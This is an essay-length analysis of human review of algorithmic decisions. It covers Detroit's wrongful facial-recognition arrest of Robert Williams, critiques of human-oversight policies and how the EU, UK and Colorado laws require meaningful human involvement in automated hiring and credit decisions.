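Stopping Smart Check also left the caseworkers' bias in place. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the move "a decision to go back to the analog process", which the city's own tests had found to be biased too. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by mid-2025. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process discriminated and added that the council had always said so.

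She and other critics wanted the city to address its distrust of welfare claimants and benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, rather than look for a fairer way to choose whom to investigate. O'Sullivan argues more generally that flagging poor families at equal rates across racial groups does not help if the mass surveillance of poor people is itself wrong. The city can reply that national law obliges it to check claims and punish errors, so some people will face investigation whoever chooses them. That is a good reason to choose them carefully, but it does not explain why the city should fund better fraud detection before anything else. De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model could also be wrong more often about some groups than others, but the people it wrongly flagged would receive an unnecessary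 offer of help rather than an investigation.

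## A wrongful arrest in Detroit and the argument that human review gives cover

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop he had last visited in 2014. Unlike the Dutch officials, who did not know why the model had selected the childcare files they reviewed, the police knew that a face match had led them to Williams, and a written notice warned them not to treat it as proof. The match was false, and his was the first publicly known wrongful arrest in the United States to follow from such an error. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, uses the case to argue that rules requiring human review can do harm because they give institutions cover for using systems they should not use.

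### Six people and one blurry photo

In October 2018, a security camera at the Shinola shop in Detroit filmed a man in a baseball cap taking five watches worth $3,800. The footage was dark and he never looked at the camera. In March 2019, an examiner at the Michigan State Police compared a still from the video with 49 million photos, according to The New York Times' *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020). CBS News (2021) reported that an old driving-licence photo of Williams, who is Black, ranked ninth among 243 possible matches. The examiner sent his name to Detroit police as an investigative lead, with a notice in capital letters that the lead was not a positive identification or probable cause for arrest.

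The most detailed account of what followed is the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), in which lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the University of Michigan set out Williams's case against the city. It contains one side's allegations, which were never tested at trial because the case settled.

| Person | Chance to stop the mistake | What happened, according to the complaint |
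|---|---|---|
| State police examiner | Reject the still as too poor to search | Sent one name, without a confidence score or the other possible matches |
| Detective | Look for other evidence | Did not check where Williams had been, and arranged a photo lineup |
| Lineup witness | Decline to identify anyone | Had not been in the shop, knew that the software had found a match, and compared six photos with a still from the video |
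| Sergeant | Refuse to approve the warrant request | Worked in timekeeping, had no experience of investigations, and signed |
| Prosecutor and magistrate | Refuse the warrant | Did not receive the video, and the request did not mention that the witness had not seen the theft |

A basic check would have cleared Williams. He was driving home from work at the time of the theft and had posted a video on Instagram. The state's database also held a newer licence photo of him, which had not come up as a likely match.

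Extra reviewers help most when they check different things. Suppose four reviewers would each catch half of all false matches on their own. If they judged independently, one false match in 16 (0.5⁴) would get past all four. If each relied on the one before, half would get through, the same as with a single reviewer.

In Detroit, nearly every check depended on the same still. The software picked Williams because he resembled the man in it, and the witness then looked for the photo that most resembled that man. Her choice added almost no evidence, but in the warrant request it looked like a second identification, made by a person.

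### The investigators take the blame

When detectives finally questioned Williams, he held the still next to his face. He recalls one of them saying the computer must have got it wrong. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks after the arrest.

James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, told CBS News that "sloppy" investigative work was to blame and that facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and removed a commanding officer from his post. The head of Rank One, which made one of the two algorithms in the state's system, also criticized the police, telling Quartz that Detroit had gone against the industry's best practice. A manager at DataWorks Plus, which supplied the system, told The New York Times that the investigation sounded "thin". NEC, which made the other algorithm, commented only that a match alone does not identify anyone.

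They were right about the investigation. But a year earlier, a police spokeswoman had defended the department by telling The New York Times that it did not make arrests based solely on facial recognition, and that the investigator had reviewed the video, interviewed witnesses and held a lineup. The department thus first cited the investigation as evidence that it used the technology safely, and later blamed it for the wrongful arrest.

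Craig also said that if police used only the software, it would misidentify people about 96% of the time. Green treats this as the system's error rate, but it was a rough estimate, and the figure is high partly because the software is designed to return many possible matches. In a list of 243, nearly everyone must be innocent, however good the software is. The tool can work only if a person makes the identification, yet the department used it for nearly two years without a policy, according to BridgeDetroit, and the complaint states that the detective had no training in it. DataWorks did not formally measure the software's accuracy or bias.

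*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the people nearest to a complex system's failure can take the blame for it, despite having had limited control over the system. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone because they protect the technology by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and operators who thought there was too much water shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made mistakes, but managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and designers had built a control room that did not show operators what they needed to know.

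The idea fits Detroit only in part. The detective had considerable control and, if the complaint is accurate, left out facts that the magistrate needed. The timekeeping sergeant is a better example, since the precinct customarily had whichever supervisor was available approve warrants. *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Clyde, 2021) describes a clearer case, in which content moderators at social networks answer for decisions about posts that software has selected, under rules the moderators did not write.

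### What the settlement changed

Detroit first responded by adding reviewers, and by 2021 two analysts and a supervisor had to agree on a match before detectives could use it as a lead. But all three were judging how much one photo resembled another, so their review had the same weakness as the earlier checks. In February 2023 police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match. Michigan Public's *Detroit Police Chief says faulty police work, not facial recognition, to blame* (2023) reported that James White, who had succeeded Craig as chief, again blamed lapses by investigators and not the technology. White had told a public hearing in 2019 that the software's false positives worried him as a Black man.

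The city settled with Williams in June 2024 and agreed to pay him $300,000, according to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. (This White is an Associated Press reporter.) The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) lists the new rules:

- Police may not put someone in a lineup because of a face match unless independent, reliable evidence also links that person to the crime.
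- A match and a lineup identification together are never enough for an arrest warrant. The detective must document other evidence, and two supervisors must sign off.
- Witnesses may not learn that software picked anyone. They see one photo at a time and must state how confident they are.
- Analysts must record the quality of the image, and how many other photos of the same person the search failed to pick out.
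- If anyone is charged, prosecutors receive these records, which defence lawyers may then be able to obtain.

The department must also train its officers and audit every case since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to get a warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. Williams told Michigan Public that he was largely happy with the agreement, though he had most wanted the police to stop using the technology (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024).

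The demand for a different kind of evidence matters more than the second supervisor, because under the first two rules even a detective who trusts the software completely has to find something else. The police have nearly stopped using the software, which the department credits to the new rules. BridgeDetroit reports that they ran about 100 searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. All nine searches in 2025 were for Black males, and only one produced a lead. The department has no figures on how many arrests or convictions have followed from its searches, so it is impossible to tell whether the searches it still runs are more reliable. It has finished the audit but could not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings.

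### Green's two flaws

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues that they share two flaws. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement of each prediction or decision, which is what a human in the loop provides.

The first flaw is that people cannot reliably do what the policies require. Green cites London police who reviewed live facial recognition matches and judged them correct three times as often as they were. He also cites studies in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check the machine, and others in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more. The ACLU of Maryland notes that in most of the known wrongful arrests over false face matches, police had received a written warning similar to the one in Detroit.

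Green explains this with an old problem in automation research. An organisation adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. He argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. But a reviewer doesn't have to be the better predictor if she has evidence the algorithm lacks. The Allegheny screeners who coped with a faulty score could open the original records. In Detroit, the police could easily have asked Williams where he was that evening, but nobody did.

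Known wrongful arrests are also a poor measure of how often review fails, since nobody counts the false leads that detectives discard. Clare Garvie, a lawyer who studies police use of the technology, told CBS News that it had probably played a part in hundreds of thousands of cases. Only three wrongful arrests were publicly known at the time. She thought there were more, because the accused person almost never learns that police used it.

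Green wrote before the most favourable field studies appeared. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills concluded that staff with a risk score did better than either staff or the score alone, which makes Green's claim that the "vast majority" of evidence is against human oversight look too sweeping for child protection. His claim holds up better elsewhere. In studies published after his article, the Greek teachers, the doctors with the failing AI and the Americans who chose from biased candidate lists all let many errors through.

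The Colorado result is also a weaker rebuttal than it seems, because staff can do better with a score than without one and still be poor at spotting its mistakes. Green accepts that algorithmic advice can improve people's predictions, but he doubts that they know when to depart from it.

The second flaw Green identifies follows from the first. If review does not work, requiring it makes a bad system look safe enough to adopt. It also moves responsibility from the leaders and vendors who chose the system to the front-line staff who use it. Green gives the example of Austria's public employment service, which uses an algorithm to help decide what support jobseekers receive. The agency praises the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics object, it describes the result as only a "second opinion" that staff will review. In Green's view, the court in Loomis made a similar mistake when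 it answered its doubts about COMPAS by pointing to judges' discretion.

Green goes further and argues that even perfect reviewers would not justify some systems. If detectives discarded every false match, police could still search the licence photos of millions of people who had done nothing wrong, and the ban he wants would be harder to win. This is an argument against surveillance more than against human review. People who think such searches are acceptable under strict rules would see effective review as a good reason to allow them, not as cover.

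### Seeming fair and being fair

Green supports his claim about legitimacy mostly with examples, but part of it can be tested experimentally. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants in two experiments to rate the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Each participant read about a human judge, an algorithm, or a judge who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision. The researchers assigned these versions at random and also varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief (Hermstrüwer, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, 2026).

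Participants thought the algorithm alone was less fair than a human judge. Adding a judge closed that gap, even when the judge barely reviewed the algorithm's recommendation. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal reviewer makes a flawed process look legitimate.

These ratings measure how fair a procedure seems to people who read a description of it. Its actual fairness depends on things they could not see, such as how many of the algorithm's errors the judge catches and whether she catches them equally often for each group. A judge who approved every recommendation would correct no errors, but if the experiments are a good guide, many people would still find the procedure about as fair as a decision made without AI.

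The results strongly support the idea that a human reviewer reassures the public whether or not the review is any good. They do not show that agencies buy worse systems as a result. Showing that would require evidence about how officials choose systems.

With a reviewer, the gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. An agency that relied on average opinion could overlook doubts among the people its mistakes are more likely to affect. Human review may also not have this effect in every setting. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes an earlier study in which the ability to contest a decision made it seem fairer, but human oversight had no detectable effect.

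### Approval before use

Green proposes two stages of institutional oversight rather than removing the reviewers and letting algorithms decide. An agency would have to justify an algorithm before using it in high-stakes decisions.

In the first stage, the agency writes a public justification. It must show that using the algorithm would not cross a "red line", such as violating human rights, and that an algorithm suits the decision. Whether it does depends on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judged by rigorous tests and open access to its code and data. The table gives Green's recommendations.

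| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit | People only |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit |

If an agency plans to have people work with the algorithm, it must also show that the proposed human review works. Green suggests running experiments, first with lay people and then with the staff who would use the tool. He also suggests monitoring the review after launch, including checking for racial differences in overrides. He would presume that review is ineffective until the agency proves otherwise.

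In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the justification and can reject it. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies would publish their plans, take comments and answer them, as they do for new regulations.

Detroit's system would probably have failed the first stage, since its supplier had not measured its accuracy and the police had no evidence that detectives could handle false matches. The proposal would also have helped with Amsterdam's welfare model, though less than one might hope, because that model did well in internal tests and disappointed only on live applications. The benefit in Colorado likewise appeared in a trial with real families. A laboratory study could easily have missed it, because staff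 did not follow the score more closely. Agencies may need a small live trial, with someone ready to stop it, before they can tell whether review works.

Institutions can also act as rubber stamps. Detroit's Board of Police Commissioners approved a facial recognition policy in 2019 amid strong public criticism, and Woodruff was arrested under that policy. Most of the bodies that examined Amsterdam's model before its pilot let it through. The experiments by Chen and colleagues point to another weakness of public approval. If people feel reassured as soon as they hear that a human will check the results, a council meeting may accept the safeguard that Green distrusts. His second stage therefore depends on the quality of the evidence that the first stage gives the public.

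### Fairness in the whole bureaucracy

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that it is a mistake to ask whether an algorithm is fair on its own. A model's statistics are a poor guide to what happens to people, because that depends on the organisation using the model. He proposes studying and redesigning the whole "algorithmic bureaucracy", including its staff, rules and appeals.

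Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. People could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they might commit, or to a score that defendants cannot challenge. He also gives the example of hiring software. Vendors advertise bias audits, but he knows of none that has let independent auditors test whether its product predicts job performance. One video-interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score when testers added a bookshelf to the background. A tool like that could treat every racial group alike and still waste applicants' time and demean them. Employers mostly use such tools for low-paid jobs, an inequality that a fairness measure applied to one system at a time cannot detect.

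Narayanan concedes that measuring discrimination has led to some repairs. For example, Amazon scrapped a gender-biased CV screener, and British police changed a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He admits that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay deeper reform. The same difficulty applies to Green's claim that human review helps keep bad systems in use.

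Green and Narayanan differ on where to put the main safeguard. Green concentrates on the decision to adopt a system. Narayanan is more worried about what people can do after a system makes a decision about them, and he blames many of the worst harms, including the Dutch childcare scandal, on missing explanations and appeals. Even a well-justified system will make mistakes, so a county that followed Green's procedure perfectly would still need to give families a way to challenge their scores.

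This is also the best reason to be careful about removing reviewers. Michigan's unemployment system made false accusations far more often when nobody checked them, and a claimant with no caseworker may have no one to call. But a reviewer inside the process is a poor substitute for an appeal. To appeal, people need to know what they are answering, and Williams found out about the face match only because of a detective's remark. New Jersey now requires that defendants be told about such matches. People who appeal also need someone who can correct the mistake. After the detectives saw that Williams was not the man in the photo, he asked whether he could go home. One of them said no, and he stayed in custody until that evening, 30 hours after his arrest.

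## Laws that require human involvement

The settlement over Robert Williams's arrest binds only one police department. Laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Colorado regulate human involvement in a much wider range of decisions, including those about jobs and loans. Newer laws define that involvement more strictly than older ones, which makes it harder for organisations to comply by appointing someone who just signs off on decisions. But none of the main laws requires an organisation to show that its reviewers make outcomes less unequal.

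### Three kinds of policy

Green sorted the 41 policies he studied by what they require of the human. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen require that people keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

The twenty policies are all laws or bills, and many follow the model of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Kenya and South Africa, for example, prohibit solely automated decisions by default, while Brazil and Uganda allow them but give people certain protections. Twelve of the policies let a person request human review after an automated decision. Green objects that this relies on people the decision has already harmed to request review, and many of them won't know they can.

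Ten of the fourteen policies on discretion concern American risk scores. Allegheny County, for instance, responded to fears about its screening tool by stating that supervisors had "full discretion over call screening decisions". The Indiana Supreme Court allowed risk scores in sentencing because it trusted trial judges to give them proper weight, much as Wisconsin's court did in Loomis. Canada has a firmer rule that requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency's use of AI could have a high impact.

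The third group is meant to prevent rubber-stamping. Green found that none of the seven documents precisely defines "meaningful", but they share some expectations. Reviewers should understand how the algorithm works, have the competence and authority to disagree with it, and weigh its output against everything else relevant to the case.

These counts don't show how common each approach is around the world, because Green looked for recent laws and added documents about two controversial kinds of risk score. The categories are still useful because each leaves a different gap. A rule against solely automated decisions may not apply once a person is involved. A rule that protects discretion does not require anyone to use it well. The effect of a rule that requires meaningful input depends on how a court or regulator defines "meaningful".

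### GDPR Article 22 and the nominal reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

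Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company whose software rejects job applicants must fit one of the exceptions and offer a review, but if it pays someone to click "confirm" on each rejection, it can argue that Article 22 no longer applies. Green points out that this gives organisations a reason to add a superficial reviewer. On a literal reading, the rule would not have covered the Dutch childcare decisions, because officials checked the files, even though they did not know why the model had selected those files.

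Data-protection authorities rejected this reading early. In joint EU guidance in 2018, they required oversight to be more than "a token gesture", and the UK regulator stated in 2020 that a decision a human merely rubber-stamps still falls under Article 22. Such guidance doesn't bind courts, but courts have since reached similar conclusions.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the agency had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would have had no effective protection, because only SCHUFA could explain the score, and it had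 not formally made the lending decision.

Under the judgment, Article 22 can still apply to a credit score when a loan officer makes the final decision. The ruling's scope is less clear. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal, and the EU court did not say how much weaker that link could be for Article 22 to apply. The score also passed from one company to another, so an employer that scores applicants with its own software could argue that its case is different.

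Dutch courts have looked more closely at the reviewers. Several drivers sued Uber after it deactivated their accounts over suspected fraud. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's explanation that its staff had investigated fraud alerts from its software before deactivating the accounts. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown that human involvement was much more than symbolic, and treated the deactivations as solely automated. Uber therefore could not rely on having human reviewers without showing what they had done.

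The Dutch data-protection authority has fined Uber €824,990,000 over fully automated decisions about drivers. The case began with a complaint involving 171 French drivers, according to *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026). Software temporarily blocked drivers it suspected of fraud and permanently removed some with low ratings. The authority also found that Uber had failed to tell drivers that these decisions were automated. Uber is appealing and says people now take part in them.

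Since these rulings, having a nominal reviewer has been a poor legal defence. The rulings are less help to people whose reviewer was real but ineffective, because Article 22 sets no standard for how often a reviewer must be right, even when it requires an organisation to provide one.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act starts from the system rather than from the individual decision. It lists high-risk uses, which include filtering job applications, scoring people's credit and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. A company generally cannot escape these rules by adding a reviewer, because they assume that one will be there. Article 14 divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it:

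1. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.
2. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the Act's other requirements.
3. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider builds them into the system, specifies measures for the deployer to take, or does both.
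4. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:
   - understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
   - remain aware of automation bias
   - interpret its output correctly
   - decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
   - interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.
5. If the system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate.

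Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer would break this rule if it bought a well-designed hiring tool but assigned oversight to an untrained temporary worker with no power to change a rejection.

Few laws mention automation bias by name. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does, describing it as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". This description fits a recruiter who accepts a bad score better than one who never notices that an applicant is missing from the list. The Act requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias, and the evidence Green cites suggests that awareness is often not enough to prevent it.

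The fifth paragraph would have applied most directly to a case like Williams's, but governments may drop the requirement in such cases. Even where it applies, neither person has to look for evidence beyond the match, so the requirement has the same weakness as Detroit's extra reviewers.

The duties for uses such as hiring were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. As of December 2026, most companies have until December 2027 to comply with the oversight requirement, according to McClune (2026) in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*. McClune complains that nobody explains exactly how to comply, how the rule will be enforced or who the human should be. McClune overstates the point about enforcement, because the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover for breaches of these duties. But an inspector could more easily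 check whether an overseer attended a course than whether she can recognise a biased score.

### The United Kingdom's new test

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, which have applied since February 2026, define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This wording closes the gap in the older law, because rejections that a clerk confirms without reading still count as solely automated.

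To decide whether human involvement was meaningful, the Act requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act doesn't list what makes involvement meaningful, but ministers can make regulations stating that particular kinds do or do not count. The regulator's 2020 guidance, which Green describes, remains a sensible starting point. Under that guidance, reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, and should weigh it alongside all the other available information.

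The UK tightened the definition but relaxed the rule that relies on it. Organisations no longer need one of Article 22's three exceptions to make a significant decision automatically, unless they use especially sensitive data, which includes a person's ethnicity and health but not their sex. In most cases an organisation may leave the decision to software if it tells people about the decision and lets them respond, get a human to intervene and contest it.

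An employer in London therefore has less reason than one in Berlin to appoint a reviewer in name only, because it faces lighter legal consequences for admitting that software made the decision. It also has less legal reason to employ a good reviewer.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The new Act, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions about jobs, education, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential public services. To meet that test, the technology's output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect its outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

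This is a much lower threshold than "solely". California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day, cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) describes the two states' thresholds as vastly different. But Colorado's Act has some wide exceptions, including one for fraud-prevention technology, so the Act might not cover a model like the Dutch childcare one.

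An employer must give notice that it uses a covered tool. If the tool influences a rejection, the employer must explain the tool's role within 30 days. The applicant can then ask to correct wrong personal data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", to have a person reconsider the decision. The Act defines meaningful human review as review by someone who has authority to change the decision and who:

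- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available
- has training in conducting the review
- does not default to the system's output
- has enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

Green could not find this sort of definition in 2022. The requirement for primary evidence fits Allegheny's experience with faulty scores. But the right to correct data does not cover "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". An applicant has the right to correct the dates of an old job, but not a low score that the model based on accurate records of unequal treatment.

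The Attorney General adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026, though as of early December they were not yet final. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text. If a tool ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person, and the employer looks at the result before or during the decision, the rules presume that the result materially influenced it. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker:

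- independently reviewed substantial information other than the tool's output
- had enough time to do so
- had the necessary authority and expertise.

The employer can also point to a decision that was inconsistent with the output. In the rules' example, a hiring manager examines work samples, interviews every candidate and sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but evidence of the review will probably rebut it. A manager who hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else could not rebut it.

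The US Chamber of Commerce wanted a narrower presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), it argued that the October draft went beyond the statute. That is hard to argue in general terms, because the Act expressly lets the Attorney General adopt presumptions about material influence. There are also good empirical reasons for this presumption, since people are often unaware of how much advice has affected them, and an employer is much better placed than a rejected applicant to find out.

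The rebuttal is the weaker part. In the hiring experiment, participants reproduced a moderately biased AI's preferences almost exactly, even though they all had the candidates' CVs. Looking at other evidence therefore does not prove that the score had no influence. Yet an employer that rebuts the presumption may owe the applicant no explanation or second review under the Act.

Staney reports that where the Act does apply, an employer has 10 days to confirm a request for human review and 45 days to complete it, and AI may not assist the reviewer. Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for enforcement in the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time post. A court order in a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules. *Colorado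 AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI sued in April over the earlier law.

### One rejected applicant under four laws

Suppose a company hires accountants in Berlin, London and Denver. At each office, 100 men and 100 women apply. Software scores every CV, and the recruiter sees the full ranking. The top 32 applicants are 20 men and 12 women, partly because the software marks down career breaks. Maya, who spent three years caring for a parent, comes 60th, and the company rejects her.

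In one version, the recruiter interviews the top 32 and never opens Maya's CV. In the other, a trained recruiter with authority to change the list takes a week to read all 200 CVs. She replaces two of the women in the top 32 with two men from further down, and still rejects Maya. The table shows how the laws would probably apply.

| | Recruiter takes the top 32 | Recruiter reads every CV |
|---|---|---|
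| GDPR (Berlin) | Article 22 applies. The company needs an exception, and in most cases must offer human review | Article 22 does not apply |
| AI Act (Berlin, from December 2027) | Applies. It is unclear whether such a brief check would satisfy the oversight duty | Applies. The company probably complies |
| UK rules (London) | The company may reject Maya automatically but must tell her, and let her respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention | Those safeguards do not apply |
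| Colorado (Denver) | The company cannot rebut the presumption. Maya gets an explanation and can ask for human review | The company can probably rebut the presumption, and then owes her neither |

The AI Act also requires the Berlin office to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, and lets Maya ask what part the system played in her rejection. These rights apply in both versions, but under the other three laws she has fewer rights when the recruiter is more careful. That makes sense if careful review protects applicants better than a right to complain does.

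In this case, the recruiter's review widened the gap between men and women. The software's shortlist included 20% of the men and 12% of the women, a ratio of 0.6. After her two changes, it included 22% of the men and 10% of the women, a ratio of 0.45. She may have had good reasons for both changes, or she may have penalized career breaks, as the model did. None of the four laws would require the company to find out which, and in Denver it could cite the changes as evidence that she did not simply follow the software.

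Maya could still sue for discrimination. Colorado's Act states that using automated technology is no defence to such a claim, and it divides fault between the employer and the developer. But she would struggle to show a pattern without the figures for the other 199 applicants.

### Evidence that review happened and evidence that it helped

The AI Act comes closest to requiring evidence about unequal outcomes. Providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to reduce them. Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies and some companies must also assess its likely effects on fundamental rights and describe their plans for human oversight. They don't have to test whether the oversight makes any difference. The GDPR and the UK rules also require risk assessments for some automated processing, but they don't require comparing outcomes before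 and after human review.

Colorado has moved away from this kind of evidence. As Davis Polk (2026) explains, the new Act omits the earlier law's impact assessments, risk-management programmes and duty of reasonable care. From 2028 the Attorney General must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many chances to fix violations it has offered, but need not report who got jobs.

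New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, with figures comparing the tool's results by sex and by race or ethnicity. In Maya's case, an audit could report the software's ratio of 0.6 but would miss the final ratio of 0.45, because it covers the tool and not the recruiter's choices.

When regulators do look at reviewers, they may be tempted to count overrides. Colorado's rules accept a departure from the tool as evidence of independent judgement, and Hennis advises that reviewers should disagree often enough to prove that they can. In the notation of the earlier model, the share of outputs that a reviewer overrides is

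override rate = ec + (1 − e)w.

Suppose the software is wrong in 10% of cases. A reviewer who overturns every error and nothing else has an override rate of 10% and leaves no errors. A reviewer who overturns a random 10% of outputs has the same override rate but leaves an error rate of 18%, which is worse than having no reviewer. An inspector who saw only the override rates could not tell the two reviewers apart.

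Colorado's requirement that a reviewer not "default to the system output" is a reasonable way to exclude rubber-stamping, but it has a similar weakness. A law elsewhere that copied it could discourage designs like Allegheny County's default for high-scoring families, which seems to have reduced a disparity.

A better test would compare the software's choices with the final decisions for each group, as the study of Jobindex did. Large employers could do this from records of scores and outcomes, but a firm that makes ten hires a year would have too little data to learn much. Employers would also need to know applicants' sex or ethnicity, and European data-protection law restricts the use of some of that information. Regulators could reduce both problems by combining data from many employers that use the same tool.

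At least one court has refused to accept human review as a substitute for evidence about bias. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled on South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition in Cardiff. The force argued that an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it. The court replied that people make mistakes too, and found that the force had broken its equality duty because it had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. That duty applies only to public bodies and others carrying out public functions, so it would not help an applicant rejected by an ordinary private company.

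## Raters and affected people who give feedback on models

The reviewers in the earlier cases could change a decision, but not how the software scored the next person. Some developers use people's judgements to change the model itself, so a single correction, mistake or one-sided view can affect everyone the model assesses later. Whether this feedback reduces bias depends largely on who gives it and how developers combine conflicting judgements.

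### Lay people correct a loan model

*Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this approach on a model that accepts or rejects loan applications. In the first study, 58 people with no background in AI had 20 minutes to look through 1,000 applications and the model's decisions. They could mark any decision as fair or unfair and change the weight the model gave to each fact about the applicant. The researchers then retrained the model offline. If a participant had marked a rejection as unfair, the researchers added that application to the training data as one that should have been accepted.

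In the second study, 66 people did a similar task, but each had a personal copy of the model that retrained as they worked. They saw how each correction changed the model's accuracy and two measures of fairness between groups, and they could undo their latest correction. Afterwards, the researchers pooled everyone's feedback and retrained a shared model offline.

The table shows results for the shared models. The last three columns give the acceptance rate of the least successful group divided by that of the most successful, so 1 means parity.

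| | Accuracy | Gender | Marital status | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, before feedback | 66.6% | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| First study, "unfair" labels added | 65.0% | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Second study, before feedback | 69.9% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Second study, "unfair" labels added | 69.2% | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Second study, labels and weights added | 68.0% | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

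Feedback in the first study narrowed all three gaps slightly but also reduced accuracy slightly. In the second, labels narrowed only the gap by marital status, and adding people's preferred weights widened all three. The age gap widened considerably. If the age group with the highest acceptance rate had a rate of 50%, the rate for the lowest group would have fallen from 34% to about 27%. Participants had seen how their own corrections affected fairness, but not the combined effect of everyone's corrections.

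Whether feedback helped also depends on the fairness measure. In the first study, equality of opportunity improved for gender, marital status and age in every version of the shared model, by 7% on average. But the gap between men and women in the accuracy of the model's positive predictions grew, though it started very small.

The participants disagreed about what fairness meant. Before the second study, 31 of the 66 chose treating people the same whether or not they belong to a legally protected group. Another 25 thought these groups should not be disproportionately disadvantaged, and nine wanted similar people to receive similar treatment. These views can conflict. If young applicants earn less, someone with the first view may accept that fewer of them get loans, while someone with the second may not.

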